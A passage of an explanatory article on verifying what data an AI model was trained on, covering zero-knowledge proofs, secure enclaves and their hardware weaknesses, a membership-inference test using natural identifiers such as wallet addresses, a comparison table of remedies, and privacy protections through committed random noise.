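A narrower check that keeps the data private could still be useful. The thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes a way to prove how much a trainer's data overlaps with someone else's private records without showing either to the auditor. A similar proof could compare a corpus with a confidential list of known propaganda without revealing the list to the developer. So far, the thesis's method covers only linear and logistic regression.

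All these proofs address whether the data shown is the data used, not whether it is clean. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list poisoning as a limitation of their system, because a developer can honestly commit to a corpus that someone else has already poisoned. The auditor still needs a way to detect the poison.

### Relying on the chip

Secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments), like the one in the Gemini test, could produce similar evidence with much less overhead. The chip signs its fingerprint of the program with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes the data it reads, outsiders can check the signed statement remotely to confirm that a particular program read a corpus with a particular Merkle root and returned a particular answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that used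 this method to show which model an auditor had tested and under what conditions.

An auditor could run a classifier this way and know that it had searched the committed corpus. Showing that the model was trained on that corpus would also require running the training on such chips or having a verifier replay parts of the training.

However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and security researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from how long operations take, some disturb the chip's power supply to cause errors, and others intercept signals between the processor and memory. A few have recovered signing keys, which would let an attacker sign statements about calculations that never took place. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, but they often do not promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine,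 as the developer usually has in an audit.

Putting the machines in a neutral data centre would reduce this risk. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests relying less on the chips by having independent devices record network traffic and verifiers rerun random samples of the work on computers with no outside connection. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where nobody should have to trust the hardware, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust it. Only enclaves are currently practical for searching billions of documents.

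### Can the model reveal what it trained on?

An auditor might instead test the finished model for traces of its training data. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in the corpus, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. But some texts are easy to predict even if they were not in the corpus. A model may predict an unfamiliar legal notice well because it was trained on thousands like it.

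Critics therefore argue that these attacks cannot prove that a developer used a data set. A result counts as proof only if a model that had not trained on the text would be unlikely to produce it. Estimating that probability requires either a second model trained without the text, which is too expensive, or comparable text that the original model certainly never saw, which is rarely available. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that some earlier successes came from comparing older training texts with newer ones, so the attacks may have detected only the difference in date. When later researchers removed such differences, most attacks did no better than guessing.

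Rossi and colleagues found a source of fair comparisons in what they call natural identifiers. These are random strings that already occur in ordinary text, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, and a model that has never seen the real one has no reason to favour it. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor collects about 100 of these strings from the data set in question.
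2. For each one, the auditor generates 127 fakes in the same format.
3. Software uses the model's predictions to rank the real string among the fakes.
4. If the model never saw the data, the real strings should be equally likely to land anywhere in the rankings. A statistical test measures how far they depart from that pattern.

Each string gives only weak evidence. In a model with 12 billion parameters, a simple loss score ranked a real string above a fake 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Combining several scores for 100 strings made the signal much clearer. Across four open models, the test correctly identified the training data in all 31 cases and raised no false alarms in seven tests on unused data. It should raise a false alarm in about one in 100 tests on unused data, but seven tests are too few to confirm that rate.

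This test could expose a developer that showed the auditor an entirely different corpus, because the model would score that corpus's real strings about the same as fake ones. It would not reveal that 250 documents were missing, since the auditor would not have their strings to test. A positive result can also mislead, because the same wallet address may appear on other websites. The test requires detailed prediction scores, which a commercial developer may not provide. Liang and colleagues' proof could supply verified scores without revealing the weights.

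### Which remedies protect privacy?

Some of these remedies establish that the data is genuine only by showing it to someone.

| Remedy | Does it tie the corpus to the model? | Can the auditor avoid seeing the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle root | No | Yes, except for documents the developer opens |
| Replay from checkpoints | Yes, apart from small additions | No, the verifier needs the data and the weights |
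| Training witness | Yes, if nobody tampers with the checker | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-party computation with receipts | Yes | Yes, if the computers do not pool their shares |
| Secure enclave | Only if the training also runs inside it | Yes, if the chip is sound |
| Natural identifiers | Partly, for data that contains them | Mostly, because the test concerns the strings |

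Choi and colleagues suggest running their replay on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which would work much like a secure data room.

An audit's answers can reveal private information even when the text stays hidden. The training witness lets a verifier check whether the developer used a particular passage, so someone could test a guess about a named person's illness. A zero-knowledge proof of the two counts that exposed Maria Lind would still expose her, and it would also confirm that both counts were correct. The audit program therefore still needs limits on its questions or noise in its answers.

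Noise could also let a dishonest developer report a count of 12 when the true count is 250 and blame the difference on chance. To prevent this, the auditor and the developer could each commit to a secret random number before the search, and the program could combine the two numbers to generate the noise. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could then show that the program used the agreed noise without revealing it to the auditor, who could otherwise subtract it and recover the exact count.
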